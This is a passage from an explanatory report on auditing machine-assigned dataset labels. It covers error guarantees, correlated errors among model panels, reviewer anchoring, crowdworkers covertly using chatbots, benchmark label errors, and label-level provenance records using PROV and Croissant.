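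In one test, Qwen3-32B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and got 21% of them wrong. With a target error rate of 10%, the method accepted 72% of the answers, and on average 10.0% of those were wrong. The choice of confidence score affects how many labels the method accepts, but not the guarantee. On difficult maths problems with a 2.5% target, the method accepted 95% of a model's correct answers using self-consistency and 27% using a score based on token probabilities.

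The two guarantees also differ in how they apply to a single dataset. PAC labelling meets its target in at least 95% of runs if the developer chooses a 5% chance of failure. Huang and colleagues limit the average error rate over many runs. In the MMLU test with 1,000 calibration items, the error rate exceeded 10% in 48% of runs, though it was at most 11.4% in nine runs out of ten. With 10 calibration items, it was at most 21.4% in nine runs out of ten.

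Huang and colleagues also ran PAC labelling on ImageNet with CLIP, an image model that mislabelled about 40% of the photographs. With a 5% error target, 12.9% of the machine labels that PAC labelling kept were wrong, compared with 5.0% for their own method. PAC labelling's target covers the whole dataset, not just the machine labels it keeps, so the 12.9% rate was not a failure. PAC labelling also kept 54% of the correct machine labels, while their stricter method kept 26%.

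### What an average guarantee allows

Both PAC labelling and Conformal Labeling would accept all the manufacturer's machine labels outside a pilot sample of 1,000 messages without further checks. Staff would find about 20 errors in the sample, which gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the error rate. This is below the 5% target for PAC labelling. The dataset would meet the target, although two out of three "fault" labels are wrong because faults are so rare.

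A stricter overall target would not solve the problem. A 1% target allows 1,000 errors in 100,000 messages. If all 1,000 errors were false alarms, about half of the "fault" labels would still be wrong.

The manufacturer could set a separate 5% target for the 2,960 messages that the model marked as faults. PAC labelling would then allow at most 148 errors among them. Even if confidence separated right from wrong labels perfectly, only the 980 correct labels and 148 wrong ones could go unchecked. Staff would have to check the other 1,832 messages, but they have time for only 1,000. After those 1,832 checks, about 13% of the remaining "fault" labels (148 / 1,128) would still be wrong, because the 5% target counts all 2,960 messages, including those that staff had relabelled "no fault".

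Conformal Labeling would come closer to what the manufacturer wants because its 5% target would apply to the accepted "fault" labels. However, it could accept at most about 1,030 of them, leaving more than 1,900 for staff to check.

Huang and colleagues found the same weakness with groups of exam questions. Their method met its target for MMLU overall but exceeded it for questions about machine learning. Running the method separately for each subject solved the problem, but each subject then needed its own calibration items.

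Separate targets would not help find the 20 missed faults. A calibration set of 500 messages labelled "no fault" would probably contain no errors. Conformal Labeling would then have no known errors to compare confidence scores with, so it would accept every "no fault" label.

### Using agreement to skip human review

Some developers use agreement among models, instead of confidence scores, to decide which labels people check. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, did this at Amazon for a dataset of 12,726 synthetic product listings in Spanish, French, Italian and German. Each item pairs a listing with a claim about the product, such as "colour: silver". The label shows whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. A program assigned the original labels when it generated the listings.

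The researchers then had seven models label every item, using three different prompts per model, and took a majority vote of the 21 labels for each item. For 11,310 items (88.9%), the vote matched the original label and no person reviewed it. An expert decided the labels for the other 1,416. The original label was wrong in about two thirds of those cases, so disagreement often indicated an error. Running the models cost $290.50 in total.

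To estimate how many errors had escaped review, an expert checked 400 of the items on which the vote and the original label agreed:

| | Items checked | Labels overturned |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 votes the same | 100 | 0 |
| Votes split | 300 | 12 (4%) |

The expert was unsure about six more. A second expert, who could not see the earlier labels, agreed with the first on 395 of the 400 items.

Scarinci and colleagues estimated from the first expert's results that 97.9% of the final labels were right. The estimate assumes that unanimous labels contain no errors and that the expert was right about all 1,416 disagreements. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 checks is consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. If 3% of the unanimous labels were wrong, the estimate would fall to about 97%.

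The paper also reports that the panel's vote agreed with the reference labels 95.0% of the time. This is much weaker evidence than the check of 400 items, because the panel had helped approve most of the reference labels.

The dataset was also easier to check this way than the manufacturer's would be. The researchers had deliberately made all three labels common, and the smallest class contained about 16% of the items. Questions about product descriptions tend to have clearer answers than questions about political bias.

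### Errors that the whole panel shares

Agreement among 21 votes is much weaker evidence than it might seem. If the errors of k voters have an average correlation r, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The average correlation in the SynthAVE panel was 0.36, so its 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. With more voters at the same correlation, that number approaches 1/0.36, or about 2.8, so adding thousands would gain less than a quarter of a vote.

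Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how often unanimous panels are wrong. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority choice of 100 people. The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

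All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli estimates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the models had erred independently. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people had agreed, the nine models together were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

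Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more similar, reducing the panel to 1.9 effective votes. Kohli also weighted the votes by each model's accuracy, but this barely improved the results.

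Errors that models share can pass both a confidence cutoff and a vote. If every model on the manufacturer's panel confidently labels praise for a barbecue's smoky flavour as a fault report, neither check would send those messages to staff. PAC labelling would count such errors in its random pilot sample, so it could still keep total error within its target, but most of them would remain in the dataset.

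To find these errors, people also have to check some labels with high confidence and unanimous agreement. They may need to check many, as with any small cluster of errors.

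## How reviewers and reference labels go wrong

Audits, statistical corrections and accuracy guarantees all treat a person's label as correct. But reviewers often see the machine label before they decide, and some ask a chatbot. They can also miss errors or apply a different definition. When a reviewer accepts a wrong label, the audit counts it as correct, and a larger sample does not fix this.

### Anchoring on suggested labels

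People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured its effect on labelling in a preregistered experiment at MIT with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main task, people labelled 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

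One group worked without help. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, one as a plain list, one as a list described as coming from AI, and one as options already highlighted on the form.

Annotators took 54 seconds per quotation without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. Assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the task better.

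Annotators' labels also moved much closer to the model's when they saw suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of annotators chose rose from 40% without suggestions to 81–87% with them, depending on how the suggestions were displayed.

The researchers then used the reviewed labels as the reference for testing GPT-4. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. For "Health Education & Support", F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both tests. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Unassisted annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while assisted annotators applied it to 19.

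The task was subjective, and even unassisted annotators often disagreed, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. Either way, GPT-4's higher F1 scores are misleading, because GPT-4 had influenced the labels used to grade it. The annotators were crowdworkers, and experts may be harder to sway.

Simple attention checks would not have revealed the problem. Annotators failed about 12% of the test questions on which nearly everyone should agree, and Schroeder and colleagues found no significant difference in failure rate between annotators who received suggestions and those who did not.

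### Effort and scepticism

Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, tested reviewers on a task with definite answers. Each of 2,784 crowdworkers looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the crowdworkers judged whether it was correct. Beck had prepared the figures by hand, basing the errors on mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

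Half the reviewers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than reviewers who only had to click "incorrect", so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. The effect on accuracy depends on how many suggestions are wrong. Two thirds of the manufacturer's "fault" labels are wrong, so a reluctance to reject them would do more harm. Beck suggests having one group judge the labels and another correct the rejected ones.

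Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of reviewers had no consistent effect, and neither did varying whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect.

About 1,200 of the reviewers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable views were less accurate, mainly because they missed more errors. In Beck's statistical model, their odds of accepting a wrong figure were about 38% higher than the sceptics'. Overall accuracy differed by only about three percentage points, partly because sceptics rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so some other difference between the groups could explain it. The fastest quarter of reviewers also did worse than the rest, by a wider margin.

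The kind of error mattered much more:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure for the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular accounting rule, and only 21% of reviewers judged it correctly. Every reviewer saw suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing them from the difficulty of the task.

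Suppose the manufacturer's staff see the machine labels during their random audit and catch only 31% of the false alarms. They would find about 6 of the 20 false alarms in the sample, so the precision of the "fault" labels would appear to be 80% instead of 33%. The estimate from prediction-powered inference would then be that about 2.4% of messages report a fault, more than twice the true share.

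Adding reviewers may not expose the problem. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality if they all saw the same suggestions. In the MIT experiment, 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five annotators when they worked without help, compared with 38% when those labels were already highlighted.

### Judging before seeing the machine label

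The most direct protection against anchoring is to have reviewers record their own label before they see the model's. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used this protocol at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators labelled short sentences in 11 languages by what they reveal about the speaker, such as "parent" or "vegetarian". A senior expert then reviewed random samples and selected disagreements between the annotators and a model. If a case was still unclear, the annotator's label stood. Duolingo could afford only one main annotator per language, so the researchers could not measure agreement between annotators.

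The model's labels were still useful because they caught some sentences that people had missed. Duolingo's original annotators, who had worked through large batches of sentences, were usually right when they applied a label, with precision above 90% for eight of the nine labels. But for many labels, they had found only about half of the sentences that qualified. One that they missed and the model caught was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which qualified for the "vegetarian" label.

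These figures probably exaggerate how often the original annotators missed a label. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the model and the original labels disagreed, and they had revised some definitions in the meantime. The model also made mistakes, such as labelling a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody's mother.

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) asked two annotators to check a model's emotion labels for 40 Polish texts, then tried hiding the labels. Without them, annotation took about 50% longer and agreement fell only slightly, so the team went back to showing the labels. With only two annotators, this is weak evidence that anchoring was harmless. Suggestions may have saved more time here than in the MIT experiment because each text needed 24 separate yes-or-no decisions.

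If blind judging took the manufacturer's staff 50% longer, they could check about 670 messages in the same time instead of 1,000, and their margins of error would be about 22% wider. That loss of precision is acceptable in an audit, since no sample size can remove the bias from anchoring. When staff only want to correct as many labels as possible, showing them the machine labels may be better.

### Planted errors and second reviewers

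A developer can also mix known errors into the review and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch a share c of the planted errors and never reject a correct label, then:

true number of errors ≈ errors found / c

Suppose staff catch 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75%, and also find 12 real ones. There are then about 12 / 0.75 = 16 real errors in total. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. In Beck's task, reviewers caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that depended on the definitions, so a developer who planted only wrong digits would have overestimated how many errors reviewers catch. Planted errors also take up reviewing time, and someone has to remove them afterwards.

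Having two people review the same labels independently gives another estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose the first reviewer finds 15 errors and the second finds 12, including 10 that the first also found. The first reviewer caught 10 of the second's 12, or 83%, so the 15 errors are probably about 83% of a total of 18. If some errors are hard for both reviewers to spot, this estimate will be too low.

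Double review takes twice the labour, and a third person may have to decide the disputed cases (*adjudicate*). A developer can reduce this work by assigning a second reviewer to only a random part of the audit. The model's label can also anchor the adjudicator, so it helps to hide which proposed label came from the model.

### Errors in reference datasets

Published benchmarks can contain many wrong labels. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that test how well models translate English into formal logic. GPT-4 generated one of them, MALLS, whose creators described the test items as human-checked.

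Two reviewers trained in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. They judged 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items wrong. In MALLS, only 3% of the formulas had notation errors that a program could easily find, while 39% were valid formulas with the wrong meaning. FOLIO's rate is high partly because 73 of its items were stories of about six sentences, and a whole story counted as wrong if one sentence was badly translated.

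The researchers tested three models against both the original and the corrected formulas:

| Model | FOLIO accuracy, original / corrected | MALLS accuracy, original / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% / 58.5% | 52.1% / 68.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% / 61.5% | 49.0% / 68.0% |

Scores rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. The three models scored within 4 points of one another on the original version of FOLIO, but Gemma led by 13 points on the corrected version. Some of the improvement may have come from the corrected lists of usable symbols that the models also received.

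Wrong references can also make a model look better than it is. The reviewers judged only 58% of the original MALLS formulas correct, but Gemma matched 66% of the originals, so it must have received credit for reproducing some wrong formulas.

Checking every item takes a lot of work, so Brunello and colleagues used a model to decide which ones people should check first. Since 42.5% of FOLIO's items were wrong, people correcting them in random order would have to review 76% of the dataset to reach 90% accuracy (42.5% × 0.24 ≈ 10% still wrong). Instead, a model judges each formula correct, wrong or uncertain, and rewrites those it does not judge correct. People then check the uncertain items first, then those judged wrong, and then those judged correct. With Gemma as the judge, people reached 90% accuracy after reviewing about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS.

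Choosing which items to check explains only part of this saving. When a model translated every MALLS sentence from scratch and a simulated reviewer checked the results in random order, the reviewer had to check 29% of them. All these figures come from a simulation in which the reviewer corrected every mistake, so real reviewers would have to check more. On a third dataset, whose formulas were already correct, the method introduced errors into up to 5% of the items.

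### Items on which competent people disagree

The two logic reviewers worked on separate halves of each dataset, then checked each other's half. For 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, they disagreed about whether the original formula was right, and they settled these cases by discussion. They also found that 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items were ambiguous, with more than one defensible translation. A test with a single reference formula marks the other translations wrong. On the corrected MALLS items, Gemma's accuracy was 86% overall but 94% on the unambiguous ones.

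A written rule can resolve some disagreements. At Duolingo, annotators differed on whether a speaker's gender could be inferred from the gender of their partner. New guidelines ruled out this inference unless the text clearly supported it. For the "male" and "female" labels, kappa between the original and revised labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese.

Other cases have no clear answer even after everyone has agreed on the rules. If a customer writes that a kettle's handle "gets quite hot", one safety engineer may reasonably call it a fault and another may not. A third vote would create a majority without adding any information about the kettle. The manufacturer could ask the customer for details or use the engineers' votes as a soft label. In tests, it could report accuracy separately for messages on which the engineers agreed, so that a defensible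 answer does not count as an ordinary mistake.

### Annotators who use language models

Some supposedly human labels come from a model. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk had used language models for a paid summarising task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They flagged 8% of participants on the research platform Prolific as likely AI users, and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

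The researchers flagged participants who admitted using AI, pasted at least once for every open question, or both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere. They could not confirm who had used AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

Reducing AI use did not guarantee good answers. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, estimated AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of the responses were very poor, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. On Prolific, they detected AI use by none of the 50 people they asked to avoid it and by 4 of the 50 they did not ask. The difference could be due to chance.

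Researchers also rely on doubtful signs of AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed responses written by AI. Nearly two thirds of the 44 cited unusually fast completion as a sign, but the suspected AI users in the drone survey typically took longer than other participants, about ten minutes compared with six. Six of the 44 had kept suspect responses in their data without marking them or treating them differently.

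Both studies concern written answers. Covert AI use is probably harder to detect in labelling, because someone can ask a chatbot for a label and click a box without pasting anything into the form.

Contractors training OpenAI's models have also used AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several had lost their jobs for it. They had been assessing chatbot responses, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*. Internal rules prohibited tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). These reports do not establish how common the practice was.

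Covert use of a model harms an audit most when the annotator consults the labelling model itself or a closely related one, because the "human" label then tends to repeat the machine label's mistakes. If a third of the manufacturer's checks reproduced the machine label, the random audit would find about 13 of the 20 errors. The manufacturer could test for this by planting messages that the labelling model gets wrong but people find easy, such as praise for a barbecue's smoky flavour. An annotator who repeatedly marks these as faults may be copying a model's answers.

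## Recording where each label came from

If the manufacturer discovers that one version of its labelling prompt was faulty, or that an annotator has been copying a chatbot's answers, it needs to know which labels to replace and which models were trained on them. Staff cannot identify the suspect labels if the dataset contains only messages and labels, so they would have to check or replace all 100,000 to be safe.

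### Choosing the fields

Which fields are useful depends on the questions staff may have to answer later. To find every label from a faulty labelling model, they need the model's exact version. A general product name is not enough, because the provider can replace the model behind it. This happened during the research for *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), which used ChatGPT to score 265 requests written by software developers. Version 5.1 scored 222 and version 5.2 scored the other 43. Because the researchers knew which version had produced which scores, they could compare each version's scores with human ones. They found no systematic difference, although only a large one would be detectable with 43 items. If a version were right 80% of the time, the margin of error on 43 items would be about 12 percentage points.

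The version matters even when the labels look right, because of the risk of subliminal learning.

Staff also need the prompt version and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs. A version number doesn't fully identify a prompt that includes different examples for each item, as the prompts in the news-bias experiment did. One wrong human label among those examples could affect every machine label made with it, so the record should also list each item's examples. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance, describes a pipeline that keeps this kind of link between human "gold" labels and machine "silver" labels.

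A yes-or-no "reviewed" field is too crude a record of which labels a person has seen. The record should show whether the reviewer saw the machine label before deciding, because seeing it can anchor the decision. It should also show why staff chose the item and its chance of selection, which is needed to correct for unequal sampling. After a correction, the earlier label should stay in the record so that staff can calculate how often the labelling model was wrong.

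*A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the annotations for one part of its data and Claude Opus 4.8 drafted those for another. A human curator then reviewed every annotation with the help of Claude Opus 4.8 and made the final decisions. These details show that the same model drafted the second part's annotations and assisted in their review, so its mistakes there were more likely to go uncorrected.

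Staff may also ask which training items share a source with the test set, and searching for duplicates won't always find them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide to generating synthetic data that protects privacy, describes a company that trains a model on synthetic data and tests it on some of the real data from which the synthetic data was generated. The synthetic items probably don't match the real ones exactly, so a search for copies would find nothing, yet the test score could still be too high. The manufacturer would have this problem if it trained on generated paraphrases of old complaints and kept the originals in its holdout set. A field that identifies each item's parent item and parent dataset would reveal the overlap.

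### Records for datasets and records for labels

A *dataset-level* record describes the whole collection. It might list the model that labelled the messages, the prompts it was given (3 and 4), and the share of labels that staff reviewed (1%). This helps someone decide whether to use the dataset, but it doesn't show which labels came from prompt 4. A *label-level* record has an entry for every label.

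Ponomareva and colleagues recommend dataset-level records for most of their purposes, because a single process usually generates a whole synthetic dataset. They make an exception for a company that generates data from two overlapping collections, because it needs example-level records to find the overlap. A training set that mixes machine labels, human labels and corrections needs label-level records, because the labels in neighbouring rows can come from different sources.

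The manufacturer can combine the two levels. If it labels 40,000 messages in one run, it can store the model version, prompt and settings once and give each label the run's identifier. Each label's record then needs only the details that differ between labels, such as the confidence score and any review.

### Datasheets and data cards

Earlier dataset documentation consisted of written descriptions. Gebru and colleagues proposed the *datasheet* in *Datasheets for Datasets*. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who maintains it. *Data cards* cover similar ground in a structured summary for people who might use the data. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, has its own version with sections on contents, biases and possible social effects.

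Prose can explain decisions, which identifiers cannot. For example, the manufacturer could use a datasheet to explain why it counts a hot kettle handle as a fault. But *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) points out that programs have difficulty reading this kind of documentation. A sentence in a datasheet about a change of prompt would not let a program select the labels made after the change.

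### The W3C PROV model

Programs can follow a label's history if developers write it in a fixed vocabulary. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general one in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes the history of any piece of data using three basic terms:

- An *entity* is a thing, such as a message, a label, a prompt, a dataset or a trained model.
- An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a labelling run, a review or a training run.
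- An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an entity or activity.

Named relations connect labels, labelling runs and the inputs to those runs. A labelling run "used" a message and a prompt, and a label "was generated by" that run. When a reviewer corrects the label, the new label is a "revision" of the old one. The manufacturer can mark the old label as no longer valid without deleting it.

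A provenance record should specify the type of each relation. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) compares two histories of a synthetic training item. In the first, a certain source produced the item. In the second, a different source produced an identical item, and someone later attached the first source's name to it. The two histories look the same if the record only links the item to the first source. The manufacturer would face the same ambiguity if a label's record listed prompt 4 without specifying whether that prompt produced the label or only checked it.

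### What Croissant 1.1 covers

Croissant is a file format for describing machine learning datasets in a way that programs can read. The industry consortium MLCommons maintains it and announced version 1.1 in February 2026. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends PROV for recording provenance and shows how to attach it at several levels:

| Level | Example in the specification |
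|---|---|
| Whole dataset | A dataset derived from ImageNet by corrupting its images |
| File | A file that a web crawl produced in October 2023 |
| Column of a table | Labels from a program named "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2" |
| Single value | A different human annotator for each image's label |

The Croissant format can record information about individual labels through *annotations*, which are extra columns that describe other columns. In the last example, one column holds the labels and another identifies the person who wrote each one. The Croissant file links the annotator column to PROV's "was attributed to" relation so that a program can interpret it correctly. The example also includes columns for each annotator's age and gender.

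The synthetic data generator example records one source for a whole column, which is enough if one program made every label. The manufacturer's label column would mix machine labels with corrections, so it would need the single-value method, with an extra column naming the model or reviewer that produced each label.

Croissant has a type for labels but no ready-made terms for some other things the manufacturer needs to record, such as a prompt version, a temperature or what a reviewer saw. Developers can add their own columns or borrow terms from other vocabularies, but the specification leaves whoever reads the file to interpret the borrowed terms. Two companies could therefore follow the format and still record prompts in incompatible ways.

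Provenance is also optional in Croissant. The specification requires general facts such as a dataset's name, creator and licence, but a valid file can omit who or what labelled the data. The number of Croissant files is a poor measure of how well people document labels. The Open Data Institute, which helped write version 1.1, counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions on Hugging Face alone, but websites can generate these descriptions automatically from the layout of the files.

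The *Croissant RAI Specification* (MLCommons, 2024), an extension for responsible AI (RAI), adds fields for labelling, including the annotation procedure, the number of human labels per item and the software used for machine annotation. Most of the fields hold free text, and none is specifically for marking data as synthetic. Croissant Baker, an MIT tool that writes Croissant files, had to add its own field for this, which the standard Croissant software accepts but does not read, according to the tool's documentation (*RAI Metadata*).

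The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) now requires responsible AI (RAI) metadata with every dataset submitted to its evaluations and datasets track. In its *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, NeurIPS asks authors whether the data includes synthetic content and tells them to name the generating model, its version and the prompting strategy. If a model labelled items and people then reviewed them, authors should describe how the two worked together. These answers describe whole stages of the work, so they would not identify which labels a person changed.

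### The record of one message

Take message 48,213 from the manufacturer's 100,000: "The manual says there is a fire risk if I cover the heater. Do you sell a stand for it?" The labelling model marks it as a fault report. The message then happens to fall in the random audit, where a reviewer labels it "no fault". The record now has two entries:

| Field | Machine label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
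| Label identifier | 48213-A | 48213-B |
| Item | Message 48,213 | Message 48,213 |
| Parent dataset | Customer messages, version 1 | Customer messages, version 1 |
| Value | Fault | No fault |
| Labelled by | Labelling model, version of 15 April | Reviewer 7 |
| Instructions | Prompt 4 | Guidelines, version 2 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 | – |
| Stated confidence | 98% | Not asked |
| Reason for review | – | Random audit, 1 in 100 |
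| Shown to reviewer | – | Message only |
| Replaces | – | 48213-A |
| Time | 4 May, 14:10 | 11 May, 09:32 |

In PROV's terms, the message and both labels are entities, the labelling run and the review are activities, and the model and the reviewer are agents.

When the manufacturer builds its training set, it saves a list of the labels it used. The list contains 48213-B, not 48213-A. The record of the training run identifies this list, the code, the classifier's starting weights and the finished classifier, C1. If the record contained only the phrase "trained on customer messages", a reader could not tell which of the two labels C1 had learned from.

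For each file, the manufacturer should also save a *checksum*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one label would change the checksum, so staff could tell whether a file had changed since it was used for training. They would need the label-level record to find out which label had changed.

### Recalling a faulty prompt

A month later, staff notice that C1 flags almost every message that quotes the heater manual. They search the training set and find 100 such messages, all from prompt 4's run. The reviewer had corrected one of them, message 48,213, but the other 99 still have "fault" labels. The 60,000 messages outside that run were labelled with prompt 3, and those that quoted other products' warnings were labelled "no fault". Staff compare the two prompts and find that someone had accidentally deleted a sentence from prompt 4 explaining that quoting a warning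 is not reporting a fault.

The recall begins with a search for every message that prompt 4 labeled, which returns 40,000. About 400 of these were in the random audit and also have human labels. The reviewers did not see the machine labels, so the prompt could not have influenced them, and the human labels can stay. If the reviewers had seen the machine labels, staff would need to check these 400 messages again.

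Staff restore the missing sentence in prompt 5, test it on the holdout set and use it to relabel the other 39,600 messages. They could save money by relabelling only the roughly 1,200 messages labelled as faults under prompt 4, but they would then miss any real faults that had been given another label. They then check a random sample of the new labels, because prompt 5 could also have problems. They leave out of the new training set any message whose label they cannot settle.

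They mark the old labels as invalid but keep them in the record. C1 learned from those labels, and anyone who later investigates C1's behaviour will need to know what they were.

Next, staff follow the links forward. C1 has labelled 50,000 newer messages, which the manufacturer used to train a second classifier, C2. Another team has trained C1 further on French messages, producing a third classifier. All three classifiers and the 50,000 newer labels are now suspect. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a similar search for privacy problems, which covers the data behind a model, then any earlier models that helped generate that data, and so on through the whole history.

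This search works only if every link identifies an exact model. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026), a study of openly released compact and adapted language models, found that such links are often scattered across papers, websites and documentation. Many records name only a model family. If the French team had written "based on our fault classifier", staff could not have told whether the team had used C1, C2 or an earlier version without the problem.

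### Why retraining may still be needed

Correcting the training set doesn't change a classifier already trained on it, so C1's weights still reflect the 99 wrong labels. Nearly every message quoting the manual was mislabeled, so C1 had few correct examples of such messages to learn from, even though 99 is a tiny number compared with 100,000.

A model on the list of suspects may not have the fault, so staff can test each classifier on new messages that quote warnings. If the French classifier handles them correctly, the manufacturer may leave it unchanged. If C1 fails, the safest remedy is to train a replacement on the corrected labels, starting from the original weights rather than C1's.

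C2 was trained on C1's labels, so the manufacturer should first replace C1, then use the new classifier to relabel the 50,000 messages, and only then retrain C2. Until C2 is retrained, the manufacturer can send staff every message that quotes a warning.

To find out whether prompt 4's labels caused the false alarms, the manufacturer could train two otherwise identical classifiers, one with those labels and one without. Chang and Zhu stress that provenance records cannot replace experiments like this. The records show how a label could have affected a model, but not whether it did.

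*DebugLM* (2026) describes a way to avoid some retraining. Developers tag training examples with their source datasets and train a language model to name the sources behind its answers in a debugging mode. They can then apply a fix aimed at one dataset while the model is in use. Developers must plan to use the method before training, and the model identifies datasets rather than individual labels. The manufacturer would have needed to treat the labels from each prompt as a separate dataset to use the method for its recall.

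### Using origins to speed up checking

Records of origin can also help people find errors. Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this with a tool named INSPECTOR in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (2024). They used a program to create new versions of labelled film reviews and tweets by changing or deleting words or adding typing errors. Each new version kept the original's label, which could now be wrong. For example, the program turned "ends up being surprisingly dull" into "up being surprising" but kept the negative label.

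INSPECTOR let users group texts by the change that produced them. After checking a few texts from a group, a user could accept the whole group at once. The tool also showed quality scores and labels suggested by GPT-3.5.

Fifteen computer science students tried to identify as many correctly labelled texts as they could, with at most 20 minutes for each task. The table compares the full tool with a version that had neither the grouping nor the suggestions and scores:

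| | Film reviews, basic / full tool | Hateful tweets, basic / full tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled texts found, on average | 82 / 277 | 63 / 259 |
| Accuracy of users' judgements | 88% / 85.3% | 89.1% / 90.0% |

Users worked three to four times as fast with the full tool, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Because the basic version had none of the aids, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from grouping. Users rated grouping by type of change as the most useful feature, at 4.5 out of 7, slightly above the suggestions and quality scores at 4.3. They gave only 1.9 to grouping by linguistic features of the original text, such as whether it described a location. Some did not see how those features related to label quality.

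Accepting whole groups is risky if the first few checks are not representative. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user has judged 11 of 14 texts in a group to be good. If the user then accepted the rest, about one in five of those labels would probably be wrong.

The manufacturer could group its messages by prompt version and product in the same way. If reviewers found several errors among heater messages from prompt 4 and none among those from prompt 3, they might spot the deleted sentence before training C1.

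### An audit of synthetic speech

In an October 2026 paper, Chang and Zhu examined how complete such records were in practice by auditing one private collection of synthetic Japanese speech. The speech imitates care workers handing over information to colleagues. People wrote short scenarios, and models turned each one into a structured note, a list of required facts and a conversation, which a speech program then read aloud.

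The audit's review sample contained 113 recordings, about an hour and a half of speech. Every recording was linked to its transcript, note and fact list, although one note had an empty field. The first fixed list of training and test data contained 221 clips, and a later one contained 313. Neither list used clips from the same scenario for both training and testing. For two training runs, Chang and Zhu could match the models' outputs to the 182 clips used for development and the 39 used for testing.

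The records of how the clips had come into existence were much worse:

- The names of the generating models did not identify fixed versions.
- Individual clips did not show which speech program or version of the code had produced them.
- One prompt, used to check the generated text, had no version number.
- A file that combined several sets of data hid some of the original scenarios.
- A later batch had no record of an automatic speech-recognition check.

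If one version of a generating model proved faulty, its developers therefore could not tell which clips in a training run that version had helped to make, even though they could list every clip in the run.

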